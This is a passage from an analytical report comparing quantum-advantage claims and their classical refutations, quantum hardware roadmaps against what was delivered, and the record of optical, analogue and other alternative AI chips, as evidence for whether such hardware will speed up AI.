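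Kshetrimayum and colleagues work for Multiverse Computing, a company that specialises in tensor networks, so they have an interest in classical methods succeeding. But they also report that the refutation has a gap, because nobody has an exact answer to compare with for the longest circuits, and the classical methods still disagree with one another over part of the range.

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

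Since November 2025 much of this contest has taken place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where teams post circuits and results for others to challenge. IBM launched it with the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, and the startups Algorithmiq and BlueQubit.

An early case involved peaked circuits, which look random but produce one particular string unusually often. The designer knows the string in advance, so checking the answer is easy. According to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, BlueQubit found the string in about two hours in October 2025 on a machine made by Quantinuum, and extrapolated that its classical method would take 3.2 million years. In December, an IBM machine solved larger versions in under 12 minutes, when a classical solution was estimated to take almost four months. By February 2026, new classical methods could solve BlueQubit's problems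 in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, faster than both quantum machines.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago reported a 70-qubit computation that took about 15 minutes and that they considered infeasible for leading classical methods (IBM, 2026). "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, who runs IBM Research.

The experiment was designed so that its fidelity could be checked. It started with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, which can entangle qubits but which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Extra qubits checked for errors, and the team kept only the runs in which no check found one. Because the correct result of a Clifford circuit is known, the team could measure the fidelity directly. It then added 468 T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where they would not disturb the checks. The checks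 therefore detected the same errors as before, and the measured fidelity, less a small deduction, also applied to the harder circuit. The team could guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.284, far above Google's 0.002. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) calculates that the team discarded about 1,700 runs for each one it kept.

The claim lasted until August, when Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) reported in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* that they had calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs. Simulating the circuit forward in time requires tracking 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Because the 70 qubits formed a line with open ends, they could instead work along it from one end to the other. Their largest table then had only 2³⁵ entries,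 which take up 256 gigabytes and fit on eight GPUs. The number of T gates did not affect the amount of computation needed.

The quantum computer had taken 16.1 minutes, so this is a weak refutation by LaRose's definitions. Manabe and colleagues projected that generating samples of the same quality would take 10.6 minutes on the same hardware, because it requires less work than checking IBM's, but they didn't run that calculation. They also found that IBM's published samples were about as good as IBM had said.

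IBM and Chicago redesigned the experiment with the three researchers who had simulated the original, and all of them were co-authors on the new paper. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which had 64 qubits and a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.349. The qubits were arranged in a ring, which removed the open ends that had made simulation easier. Manabe and colleagues judged that their method could not simulate the new version.

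In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues showed in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) that eight H200 GPUs could generate the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. The GPU samples also had a much higher fidelity, at least 0.908. They call the running times equal within the uncertainty, so strictly this is another weak refutation, although 16 GPUs would take half as long. They also simulated an older 70-qubit experiment without T gates in 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 on the quantum computer. The experimenters had estimated that classical methods might need as long as 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 million billion years.

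The error checks made the 64-qubit circuit easier to simulate. Good checks leave few places where a T gate can go undetected, and most of those are near the end of the circuit. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers and only one was in the first 50. Late T gates make the classical calculation somewhat longer but don't enlarge its biggest tables.

Within a week of this result appearing on the Tracker, the experimenters posted a third version with 35 T gates in the first half. The best simulation of it that Qiu and colleagues found needs a table with 2⁶¹ entries, about two million times more than their program can handle. But the guaranteed fidelity fell to 0.162. Qiu and colleagues show that easier checking does not always mean easier simulation, so a later design might be both easy to check and hard to simulate.

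### Claims that are still standing

D-Wave's claim is the hardest to classify. Its machines are annealers, which start all the qubits in a superposition and gradually strengthen a programmed set of interactions between them, rather than running a sequence of gates. D-Wave used them to simulate disordered magnets in several arrangements. It found that its machine's error stayed roughly constant in most arrangements as the magnets grew, while the memory needed by a standard classical method grew exponentially. From this it estimated that matching its largest results would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

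In March 2025, researchers at the Flatiron Institute responded with simulations that used belief propagation, the technique that had worked against IBM's claim. Kshetrimayum and colleagues report that these simulations were more accurate than the annealer on square and diamond lattices and about as accurate on cubic ones. The computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits, and the researchers simulated systems of more than 300 qubits. Hernández (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, likewise reports that classical computation is more accurate than the annealer for some of these magnets.

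In D-Wave's favour, the Flatiron group did not attempt the most complex arrangement, the largest three-dimensional systems or the longest runs, and its classical method was slow by comparison, taking about an hour for a 50-qubit diamond lattice. But D-Wave's estimate of millions of years assumed a tensor network with the qubits arranged in a line, the same weak classical method that IBM had used for comparison in 2023. *Tensor Networks for Materials Simulation and Quantum Chemistry* (2026) cautions that the failure of tensor networks is not enough to show that a problem is intractable for classical computers. "Challenged" seems the fairest status, since classical methods have matched only part of the claim.

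Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of 2025 has held up better. The machine runs a random circuit on 65 qubits, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. The version behind the claimed advantage goes through this cycle twice. The result is a single number that another quantum computer could reproduce, and Google estimated that a supercomputer would take 13,000 times as long to calculate it. Google had not tested belief propagation, the obvious threat given its record. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues did so in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) and found that the method could not handle even 23 qubits with moderate computing resources. Google's circuits produce so much entanglement that the method's tables can't be compressed without losing the answer. This is good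 evidence against one family of methods, but it comes from Google's own team, and somebody may still find a different approach that works.

Claims based on random circuit sampling have lasted best. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) notes that Google's 2019 random circuit experiment is the only one that anyone has simulated classically, though simulating USTC's 56-qubit experiment is now feasible. Later experiments used up to 83 superconducting qubits and 98 trapped ions, with lower error rates. A classical simulation can exploit the noise, but this reduces the computation needed only in proportion to the fidelity, which is far too little for circuits of this size. Google estimated that simulating its 67-qubit circuit would take the Frontier supercomputer 10,000 years, or 12 years if it could also use its disks as memory.

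A sceptic can object that these claims survive partly because nobody can check them. The score depends on the ideal probability of each string, which classical computers can't calculate, so experimenters extrapolate from smaller or simpler circuits. IBM argues on its page about the Tracker that without verification such experiments aren't valid examples of quantum advantage. Hangleiter disagrees, because different ways of extrapolating give consistent scores, and when classical computers became able to calculate Google's 2019 score directly, it matched the original estimate. That match is a real test of the method, although it covers only the smallest experiment. When Hangleiter informally polled other quantum scientists, fewer than half thought that anyone had achieved quantum advantage.

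### The count to December 2026

The table below extends LaRose's list using the same definitions. It includes the later experiments that Hangleiter describes and the main claims linked to the Tracker, but not all of the Tracker's submissions, which already numbered 30 by early 2026.

| Published | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Quantinuum, 56-qubit random circuits | Unrefuted |
| 2025 | USTC, 83-qubit random circuits | Unrefuted |
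| 2025 | Latest boson-sampling experiment | Unrefuted |
| 2025 | Google, Quantum Echoes | Unrefuted |
| Oct 2025 | BlueQubit, peaked circuits | Refuted in about 4 months |
| By Jul 2026 | 70-qubit circuit without T gates | Refuted within a year |
| 2026 | Quantinuum, 98-qubit random circuits | Unrefuted |
| Jul 2026 | IBM and Chicago, 70-qubit line | Weakly refuted in about a month |
| Jul 2026 | Qedma, simulating magnets on 74 qubits | Unrefuted |
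| Jul 2026 | Algorithmiq, simulating a disordered material | Unrefuted |
| 2026 | IBM and Chicago, 64-qubit ring | Weakly refuted within 4 months |
| Sep 2026 | IBM, a 19-second computation | Unrefuted |
| Nov 2026 | IBM and Chicago, ring with more early T gates | Unrefuted |

Among the unrefuted claims, the Tracker lists the Qedma and Algorithmiq results as candidates that need more testing. Qedma's team compared its results with two large classical calculations, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, that began to disagree with each other partway through. It also reproduced some of its 51-qubit results on Quantinuum's machines. Algorithmiq's answer stayed nearly the same under five different noise settings, but PostQuantum points out that this puts no bound on its error. *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) reports the September claim,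 with an estimated classical runtime of up to a century.

With D-Wave moved to "challenged", 4 of the 24 claims are refuted, 6 weakly refuted, 3 challenged and 11 unrefuted. Four of the unrefuted claims are less than five months old.

Claims about some types of task have lasted much better than others. Only one of the eight claims about random circuits has been refuted, even weakly, compared with four of the five about boson sampling. Claims from four of the five experiments with peaked or Clifford-based circuits, which make the output easier to verify, have also been refuted, and the fifth appeared only last month. Of the five claims about physics simulations, IBM's from 2023 has been refuted, D-Wave's has been challenged, and the other three have not been refuted.

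Among the ten claims that were refuted, the median time to a first refutation, weak or full, is between four and eight months. The range reflects the uncertain date of the experiment without T gates. This median is too low as a guide to new claims because it leaves out every claim that survived, and it could include a claim made in 2026 only if that claim was refuted quickly.

Six of LaRose's 11 entries fell, after 12 days, 6 weeks, 12 months, 23 months, 24 months and 30 months. The other five have already lasted longer than 30 months, so the median survival time for all 11 is 30 months, whatever happens to those five.

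The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the open cases and so covers all 24 claims. At each failure, it calculates what fraction of the claims that had lasted that long survived, then multiplies these fractions together. By this estimate, about two thirds of claims last more than a year and slightly over half last more than two. The estimate drops below half at 30 months, the same median as before. If the Flatiron result counted as a weak refutation of D-Wave, the median would be 24 months.

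These figures are rough. Two papers account for six of the ten failures, so classical methods have had fewer than ten independent successes. Researchers also try much harder to refute some claims than others, so an unrefuted claim may have attracted little attention. Full refutation is rarer and can take much longer, as Google's 2019 experiment showed.

### Why a lasting claim says little about AI

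If Google's 67-qubit experiment is never refuted, it will be strong evidence that a quantum computer can do something no classical machine can, and that engineers can control dozens of qubits well enough to do it. Both matter for the long-term prospects of quantum computing. But a forecaster could still learn almost nothing from it about whether quantum computers can train or run AI models, because researchers chose the task to be as easy as possible for a quantum computer and as hard as possible for a classical one. Hangleiter, who defends these experiments, calls the task "(nearly) useless".

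The task also avoids the main obstacles to quantum machine learning. The only input is a description of the circuit, so there is no large dataset to load. The output is a random string, so there are no billions of weights to extract. The output can also be very noisy. Researchers can claim quantum advantage for a superconducting machine with a fidelity of 0.1%, because a small statistical bias across millions of samples is enough. By contrast, a language model that gave the right next word once in a thousand attempts, and random words otherwise, would be worthless.

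The computations are also tiny by AI standards. IBM's 70-qubit circuit had 2,415 two-qubit gates. Applying a single 8,192-by-8,192 matrix to one token takes about 67 million multiplications, and a language model applies many such matrices to every token. The quantum circuit is hard to simulate because its few gates create so much entanglement, which ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't need.

Physics simulations are closer to being useful. Google has used small versions of the Quantum Echoes measurement to help interpret data on molecular structure. But better chemistry data would not make language models cheaper to train.

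## Quantum hardware roadmaps compared with what was delivered

The quantum algorithms proposed for AI need error-corrected machines far larger than those used in the advantage experiments, so claims of an imminent speedup depend on when companies can build such machines. Many companies publish roadmaps with dates. The track records of seven companies suggest that these dates are fairly reliable for the number of qubits on one chip and for narrow measures of quality, but much less reliable for machines made of several linked chips. No company has clearly met a deadline for useful output.

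### IBM's record since 2020

IBM has the most detailed public record. In September 2020, it promised a 127-qubit chip in 2021, a 433-qubit chip in 2022 and a 1,121-qubit chip called Condor in 2023 (IBM, 2020). It delivered the first on time (IBM, 2022), the second in 2022 (Technology Magazine, 2023) and Condor on 4 December 2023 (Scientific American, *IBM Releases First-Ever 1,000-Qubit Quantum Chip*). IBM's chips had grown from 65 qubits to 1,121 in a little over three years.

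IBM had also promised that Condor would be an "inflection point", marking the company's ability to implement error correction and letting it look for problems where quantum computers beat the best supercomputers. Fortune (2020) wrote that Condor could be IBM's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. When the chip arrived, IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023) described Condor's performance as "comparable" to that of the previous year's 433-qubit chip.

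Extra qubits help little if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one two-qubit gate in a thousand fails and every qubit takes part in one gate per layer. Ten layers on 1,121 qubits then take about 5,600 gates, and the chance that none of them fails is about 0.4%. On 133 qubits the chance is about 52%. IBM introduced the 133-qubit Heron chip alongside the 1,121-qubit Condor, and based its later hardware on Heron because it performed three to five times better than the earlier 127-qubit chip. The machines IBM now offers have 120 to 156 qubits, according to its *Hardware for useful quantum computing*.

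IBM also missed its targets for linking chips. In 2022 it promised a 1,386-qubit system of at least three linked processors in 2024 and a 4,158-qubit system in 2025. It delivered neither on time. *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (Gibson, 2026) reports that IBM connected two of its processors in 2026 and transferred quantum states between them with 99.3% fidelity, or about seven errors per thousand transfers. IBM is aiming for one per thousand. It now plans a linked system with 1,040 qubits for 2027, three years after it had planned to deliver a larger one.

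### When the measure changes

Forecasters who check only the latest roadmap will miss some of these failures. In 2022, IBM used the name "Kookaburra" for a 1,386-qubit processor due in 2025. In June 2025, it used the name for a different machine, a module that stores and processes error-corrected information, due in 2026 (IBM, 2025). IBM had dropped the original target, but comparing only the names and dates would suggest a one-year delay.

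IBM has also changed its headline measure more than once. In 2020 it promised to double its machines' quantum volume every year, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *IBM Promises Steady Quantum Computing Progress Through 2023*. Quantum volume is 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the largest random circuit, n qubits wide and n layers deep, that a machine can run reliably, so doubling it means adding one qubit and one layer to that circuit. IBM's 2022 and 2023 roadmap announcements don't mention quantum volume. The 2022 roadmap is mostly about qubit counts, and the 2023 roadmap mostly about how many gates a machine can run before errors spoil the result.

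In 2026 IBM was counting "programmable" qubits, which it defines as those that can be used directly. Its next chip, Nighthawk r3, will have 520 programmable qubits and 2,034 physical qubits in total. IBM had also reduced the number of processors it intended to link in 2027 from nine to two while keeping the total number of qubits the same, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026). Nine of the current 120-qubit chips would have had 1,080 qubits, and two Nighthawk r3 chips will have 1,040 programmable qubits. IBM will reach nearly the same number with much less of the linking it has found difficult.

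Some of these changes were improvements. Gate counts are a better guide to what a machine can do than qubit counts, and counting programmable qubits is more conservative than counting physical ones. IBM keeps its old roadmaps online, with a notice that it has since updated them. But the 2022 page now shows a chart from August 2024 below the original, so forecasters should save a dated copy of any roadmap they want to score later.

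### A scorecard for seven companies

The table covers 19 promises with a reasonably clear measure and a deadline of 2026 or earlier. Quality measures include working prototypes of error-correction parts. Useful output, generously defined, includes beating classical computers at any task.

| Promise made | Due | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Component counts** | | | |
| IBM, Sep 2020 | 2021 | 127 qubits | Met |
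| IBM, Sep 2020 | 2022 | 433 qubits | Met |
| IBM, Sep 2020 | 2023 | 1,121 qubits | Met in December |
| D-Wave, Oct 2021 | 2023–24 | 7,000-qubit annealer | Missed; about 4,400 qubits in May 2025 |
| IBM, May 2022 | 2023 | 133 qubits with new control hardware | Met in December |
| IBM, May 2022 | 2024 | 1,386 linked qubits | Missed |
| IBM, May 2022 | 2025 | 4,158 linked qubits | Missed |
| Quantinuum, Sep 2024 | 2025 | 96 qubits | Met in November, with 98 |
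| **Quality measures** | | | |
| Honeywell (now Quantinuum), Mar 2020 | 2025 | Tenfold more quantum volume every year for five years | Met in May |
| IBM, Sep 2020 | 2023 | Condor able to implement error correction | Missed |
| IonQ, Dec 2020 | 2025 | 64 "algorithmic qubits" | Met in September, by a revised definition |
| IBM, Dec 2023 | 2024 | 5,000 gates | Met |
| IBM, Jun 2025 | 2025 | Loon, a test chip for error-correction parts | Met in November |
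| IBM, 2025 | 2026 | Real-time error decoder | Met a year early |
| IBM, Nov 2025 | 2026 | 7,500 gates | Met in September |
| **Useful output** | | | |
| Google, 2017 | 2017 | Beat classical computers at one task | Missed; claimed in October 2019 |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 2023 | Commercial quantum computer | Missed |
| PsiQuantum, 2021 | 2025 | Commercial quantum computer | Missed |
| IBM, Nov 2025 | 2026 | Quantum advantage | IBM says it met this; disputed |

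Companies met five of eight targets for component counts, six of seven for quality, and none of the three for useful output whose outcomes are undisputed. Twelve of the 19 targets are IBM's, so these rates mostly reflect its record. The list also leaves out promises too vague to score. In 2022, for example, IBM expected to start prototyping applications within a year, with machine learning as its first test case. It thought developers would be able to "explore" such applications by 2025, which they could do even if none of the applications worked.

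Companies also met near-term targets more often than distant ones. Of the nine targets due within about a year and a half, they met seven and missed one, and the other is disputed. Of the ten set two or more years ahead, they met four. A company making a promise for next year usually knows what already works in its laboratory. Predictions that quantum computers will transform AI concern 2030 or later, so the lower success rate is more relevant to them.

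Even the successes can sound more impressive than they are. Quantinuum raised its quantum volume from 64 to about 8.4 million, but this corresponds to an increase in circuit size from 6 qubits to 23, which a laptop can simulate. Making the machine far less error-prone was a real engineering achievement, but its computing power for users did not grow 130,000-fold. IonQ reached its 64 algorithmic qubits after changing the definition in 2022. Quantinuum, a competitor, argues that the revised measure makes noisy machines look better than they are. IonQ's June 2025 roadmap counts logical qubits instead.

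IBM met two gate-count targets, running 5,000 gates in 2024 (IBM, 2024) and more than 7,500 on a 120-qubit chip in September 2026 (Gibson), a few months ahead of the deadline reported by Live Science. The second success was only partial, because IBM used a single chip and its roadmap had envisaged up to three linked modules.

The dispute over IBM's last target is about what counts as advantage. IBM meant solving a problem better than all classical-only methods, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025). Within about a month, classical computers matched one of the experiments IBM published in July 2026, but others remain unmatched. IBM and Algorithmiq have since run a harder version of their simulation, which they estimate would need 240 times more classical memory. If that result remains unmatched, IBM will have met its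 target on time, though without producing anything a business would obviously pay for.

*Top quantum breakthroughs of 2025* (Korolov, 2025) lists claims of commercial use. The bank HSBC reported 34% better bond-trading predictions with an IBM quantum machine than with classical computing alone, and the carmaker Ford Otosan uses a D-Wave annealer in production and cut its scheduling time from 30 minutes to under five. These reports don't establish that the quantum machines beat the best classical alternative. In the same article, Sridhar Tayur of Carnegie Mellon University complains that companies haven't documented which classical computer they used or how much of the running time was quantum. John Preskill was more cautious a month later, saying in Quantum Frontiers that current machines had "limited commercial value".

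### Microsoft's topological qubits

Microsoft chose to pursue topological qubits, which could make most other roadmaps obsolete if they worked. A topological qubit would store information jointly in Majorana zero modes, which are states at the ends of tiny wires. Noise at only one end could not corrupt the information, so engineers would need far fewer extra qubits for error correction.

In 2018 a Microsoft-backed group in Delft reported strong evidence for these states in *Nature*, and a Microsoft executive said the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. Two outside physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, examined the group's unpublished data and found measurements that did not fit the conclusion. The group retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour.

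Microsoft renewed its claim in February 2025 with Majorana 1, a chip that it said contained eight topological qubits, and predicted useful machines in "years, not decades". The paper published in *Nature* at the same time described only a way to read out a device that might contain Majorana modes. The journal's editors noted in the review file that the results were not evidence that the modes were present.

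Microsoft replied that it had submitted the paper nearly a year earlier and had made and tested qubits since then. Its lead researcher, Chetan Nayak, showed newer measurements at a physics conference in March 2025, but several physicists in the audience found the signal too noisy to settle the matter. In Microsoft's favour, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had reviewed the company's plans in detail and admitted it to the last phase of a programme on unconventional quantum designs.

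The retraction doesn't refute the 2025 claim, which concerns different devices. But Microsoft has already missed its commercial deadline and must first show that its qubits are topological, while other companies are trying to improve qubits that everyone agrees exist. Lists of milestones often omit this difference. Korolov's list includes Majorana 1 among the hardware breakthroughs of 2025 without mentioning the dispute.

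### Error correction has moved faster than some plans

Some roadmap milestones are reached early, so sceptics can also go wrong by assuming that every roadmap is too optimistic. The clearest example is IBM's error decoder, which has to keep up with the quantum chip. Tom's Hardware reports that the decoder takes less than 480 nanoseconds, about a tenth of the time earlier versions took, and that IBM reached this milestone a year ahead of schedule.

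In December 2024, Google reported a more important result, a logical qubit that improved steadily as it grew. Error correction helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because above it extra qubits introduce more errors than they remove. Theorists had established by late 1996 that reliable quantum computation was possible below such a threshold, but for decades nobody could show this improvement.

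Google showed on its Willow chip that quantum error correction works for a memory, which stores one logical qubit without computing on it. Researchers encoded the qubit in grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 data qubits, and each step up cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest grid used 101 physical qubits, including those that check for errors, and had an error rate of about 0.14% per correction cycle. If each further step brought the same improvement, reaching one error in a million cycles without better hardware or codes would take a 27 × 27 grid, or about 1,460 physical qubits for one logical qubit.

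In June 2026, Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* reported a promise of useful, error-corrected quantum computing as soon as 2028, though many people in the field still expected it to take five to ten years. It is too early to know whether that promise will be kept. No company has clearly met a deadline for useful output, so there is little reason to rely on this one. But recent progress in error correction makes the 2028 promise more plausible than a similar promise would have been in 2020.

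### Falling estimates for breaking encryption

Researchers can also bring a useful machine closer by finding a way to do the same job with fewer qubits. The best-studied example is factoring the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much of the internet's traffic. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that this would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million, assuming the same error rate of one in a thousand and the same kind of flat chip.

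Preskill attributes the savings to three changes. Gidney used approximate arithmetic, which needs fewer logical qubits but has to run a few times longer because it fails more often. He also packed idle logical qubits more densely and found a more efficient way to perform the gates that are hardest to perform with error-correcting codes.

If the number of qubits doubles every year, as it roughly did on IBM's early roadmap, a twentyfold reduction in the qubits required means a large enough machine arrives about 4.3 years sooner, even though the hardware improves no faster. Forecasters who track only hardware would not have anticipated this.

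In March 2026, researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic calculated that about 10,000 qubits made of single atoms could in principle run Shor's algorithm at a size that threatens real encryption. With 26,000 atoms, the machine could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption in days. McArdle and colleagues collected an estimate of 1.9 million qubits and 17 minutes for a superconducting machine to do the same, so the atomic design would need about 70 times fewer qubits but take hundreds of times longer. It needs fewer qubits because lasers can move atoms next to one another, which allows much denser error-correcting codes than a flat chip does.

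Ten thousand atoms is not far beyond what laboratories can already hold. Korolov describes a Caltech experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms and kept them in superposition for 13 seconds, but it did not run an error-corrected computation. In December 2025, Preskill said that atomic machines still made more errors than their best rivals and needed a way to replace atoms lost during long computations.

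These savings matter less for AI than for encryption. Denser codes and cheaper gates would help almost any quantum algorithm, but the arithmetic improvements are specific to factoring. Atomic machines are also slow. Preskill estimates that one round of error checks takes around a millisecond, compared with microseconds on some solid-state machines. With a quadratic speedup, gates a thousand times slower would make the break-even time a million times longer. Preskill notes that moving atoms reduces the number of checks, which offsets part of the slowdown. Fewer qubits can therefore bring code-breaking closer, because Shor's algorithm has an exponential speedup, but they do almost nothing for the quadratic speedups common in machine learning.

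### How forecasts have done

The most careful early extrapolation was *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), by Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel. They combined data on the size and error rates of past machines into one index, which estimates how many highly reliable logical qubits a machine could support. Assuming that exponential progress continued, they gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that any quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number before 2039.

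The first forecast was right by their index, which requires enough good qubits for at least one highly reliable logical qubit. At the end of 2025, the superconducting machines with the best error rates had a little over 100 qubits, and a logical qubit of that quality would have needed thousands. Someone who counted Willow's memory as a proof of concept would score the forecast differently. The second forecast looks less safe than it did in 2020 because it assumed the large overheads of the error-correcting codes standard then. Forecasts based on hardware trends can fail when theorists change how much hardware is needed.

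Panels of experts have also been cautious. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that it would be highly unexpected for anyone to build, within a decade, a quantum computer that could break 2,048-bit encryption. Nobody has built one so far, with two years left. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, experts on average put the chance of such a machine within ten years at roughly a fifth to a third. Nobody can score that forecast before 2034.

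Individual forecasts by people in the industry vary much more. Fortune reported in 2020 that Hartmut Neven expected Google to build a million-qubit machine by 2030. Google's best chips have a little over 100 qubits, so the count would have to grow about tenfold a year for four years. IBM's count grew about 2.6-fold a year during its rapid expansion from 2020 to 2023. At the other extreme, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the main competing product, said in January 2025 that useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away. Even the early end of that range is still 13 years off.

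Quantum hardware may improve faster than past trends suggest because investment has grown. Quantum companies raised $3.77 billion in equity in the first nine months of 2025, nearly three times as much as in all of 2024, according to figures Korolov cites. Independent testing has also improved. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is assessing whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. It chose 11 companies for its second stage in November 2025, and IBM (2026) announced in October that it had reached the third, in which outside experts test the hardware. IBM's plan passed a detailed review to reach this stage, but the machine may still not work.

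### What the current roadmaps would deliver

IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first large error-corrected machine, in 2029. It is designed to run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. IBM first gave that date in December 2023 and hasn't moved it since, which is a good sign. But Starling would have to run about 13,000 times as many gates as the 7,500 possible in September 2026, roughly three years earlier. Past growth in gate counts is a poor guide to whether IBM can do this, because the increase depends almost entirely on making error correction work at scale. The next test is the redesigned Kookaburra module, due by the end of 2026.

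IonQ's roadmap projects 8,000 logical qubits in 2029, 40 times as many as the 200 on IBM's, and 80,000 in 2030. Logical qubits can differ greatly in reliability, so a forecaster should ask for their error rates before comparing the companies' figures.

Preskill thinks a wide range of scientific and commercial applications will need billions or trillions of two-qubit gates. Starling would fall short even if it arrived on time. IBM's next planned machine, Blue Jay, would reach a billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits in 2033.

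Starling would have more than enough logical qubits for the film-review classifier that Zhao and colleagues studied, which needs 54, but the number of gates it can run would be a problem. Markidis's small test circuits used roughly a thousand gates per sample. At that rate, Starling could process about 100,000 samples before reaching its gate limit, and fewer if we count the extra gates that error-corrected machines need for small rotations. Ordinary neural networks would be even harder to run. Applying one 8,192-by-8,192 matrix to one token takes 67 million multiplications, each of which would need many quantum gates, so Starling could not finish even that one step by direct calculation.

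## Optical, analogue and other alternative chips, and the graphics processors that succeeded

Quantum computers are one of several kinds of machine that people have expected to overtake ordinary chips. To assess how the others fared, a forecaster needs a rule for choosing which machines to include that doesn't depend on whether they succeeded. Otherwise the list will contain whichever successes or failures come to mind first.

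The count below includes a family of chips if it worked very differently from the dominant processors of its time, its backers publicly claimed at least a tenfold gain in speed or energy efficiency, and somebody built working hardware. Chips that share a principle count as one family. A family succeeds if several large AI developers come to use it routinely. Eight well-known families qualify: superconducting logic, HP's memristor computer, optical multipliers, analogue in-memory chips, brain-inspired chips, thermodynamic chips, graphics processors, and digital chips designed for neural networks, such as Google's TPU. Lesser-known families would also qualify, but many are obscure because they failed, so the success rate among these eight is probably higher than the rate among all qualifying families.

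### Two projects that stalled on memory

Superconducting logic is the oldest of the eight. Its switch, the Josephson junction, consists of two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. It can switch in a few trillionths of a second on very little energy, but only within a few degrees of absolute zero. IBM began work on it in the 1960s and hoped for a computer more than ten times as fast as its mainframes. It cancelled the project in 1983, when the fast memory chips were proving hard to make and silicon had improved enough to shrink the expected lead. Snowcap Compute, a startup that designs superconducting chips for AI, raised $23 million in 2025 and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026.

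A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through it and persists when the power is off. HP reported making one in 2008 and planned to sell memristor memory by 2013. In 2014 it announced The Machine, a computer built around a huge pool of this memory, which it said would be six times as powerful as existing servers and use about 80 times less energy. The memristor memory was never ready, and the prototype that HP's successor company showed in 2017 used 160 terabytes of ordinary memory chips instead. The Machine never became a product.

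### Multiplying with light

An optical multiplier represents one number as the brightness of a beam and another as the fraction of light that a component lets through. If a beam of brightness 0.6 meets a component that transmits half the light, it comes out with brightness 0.3. Detectors add up the beams, so a grid of such components can multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in about the time light takes to cross the chip. In 2017 researchers at MIT demonstrated a small optical chip of this general kind and said the approach could use less than a thousandth of the energy per operation that electronic chips need.

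Lightmatter, a startup with roots in that research, has built the most impressive optical processor so far. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the processor ran unmodified standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, almost as accurately as a 32-bit digital computer. Earlier optical chips had run only simplified tests. The processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule. The H100 GPU performs 990 trillion a second on up to 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule. By these peak figures, the optical processor was less efficient than the H100, which had already been on sale for more than two years.

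Lightmatter called the processor a look ahead and said that today's problem was connecting millions of chips. The products it announced in October use light to carry data between chips (Lightmatter, 2026). Light is well suited to that job, and faster links would help AI companies use more GPUs and TPUs rather than replace them.

Other groups are still trying to compute with light. In June 2026, the German company Q.ANT ran an image-generating model and a recurrent network on its optical chip, which Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* describes as the first complex, "production-relevant" AI workloads on the company's hardware. In November it ran a language model on an optical chip and an AMD graphics processor working together. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) says commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027. In April, *Deep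 neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) presented a machine that fits a standard server rack and works with the popular AI software PyTorch. Its optical grid has nine inputs and three outputs, so it does 27 multiplications at a time, compared with 65,536 for Google's first TPU in 2015.

### Analogue computing in memory

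Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up, so the column computes a weighted sum without moving any weights. This could be a large advantage because data movement has become the main bottleneck in AI hardware, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap whose co-authors include researchers from Nvidia, Google and AMD.

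Analogue neural-network chips date back to at least 1989, when Intel introduced one. The recent startup Mythic ran out of money in 2022, then recovered and raised $125 million in December 2025, advertising a hundredfold energy advantage over GPUs.

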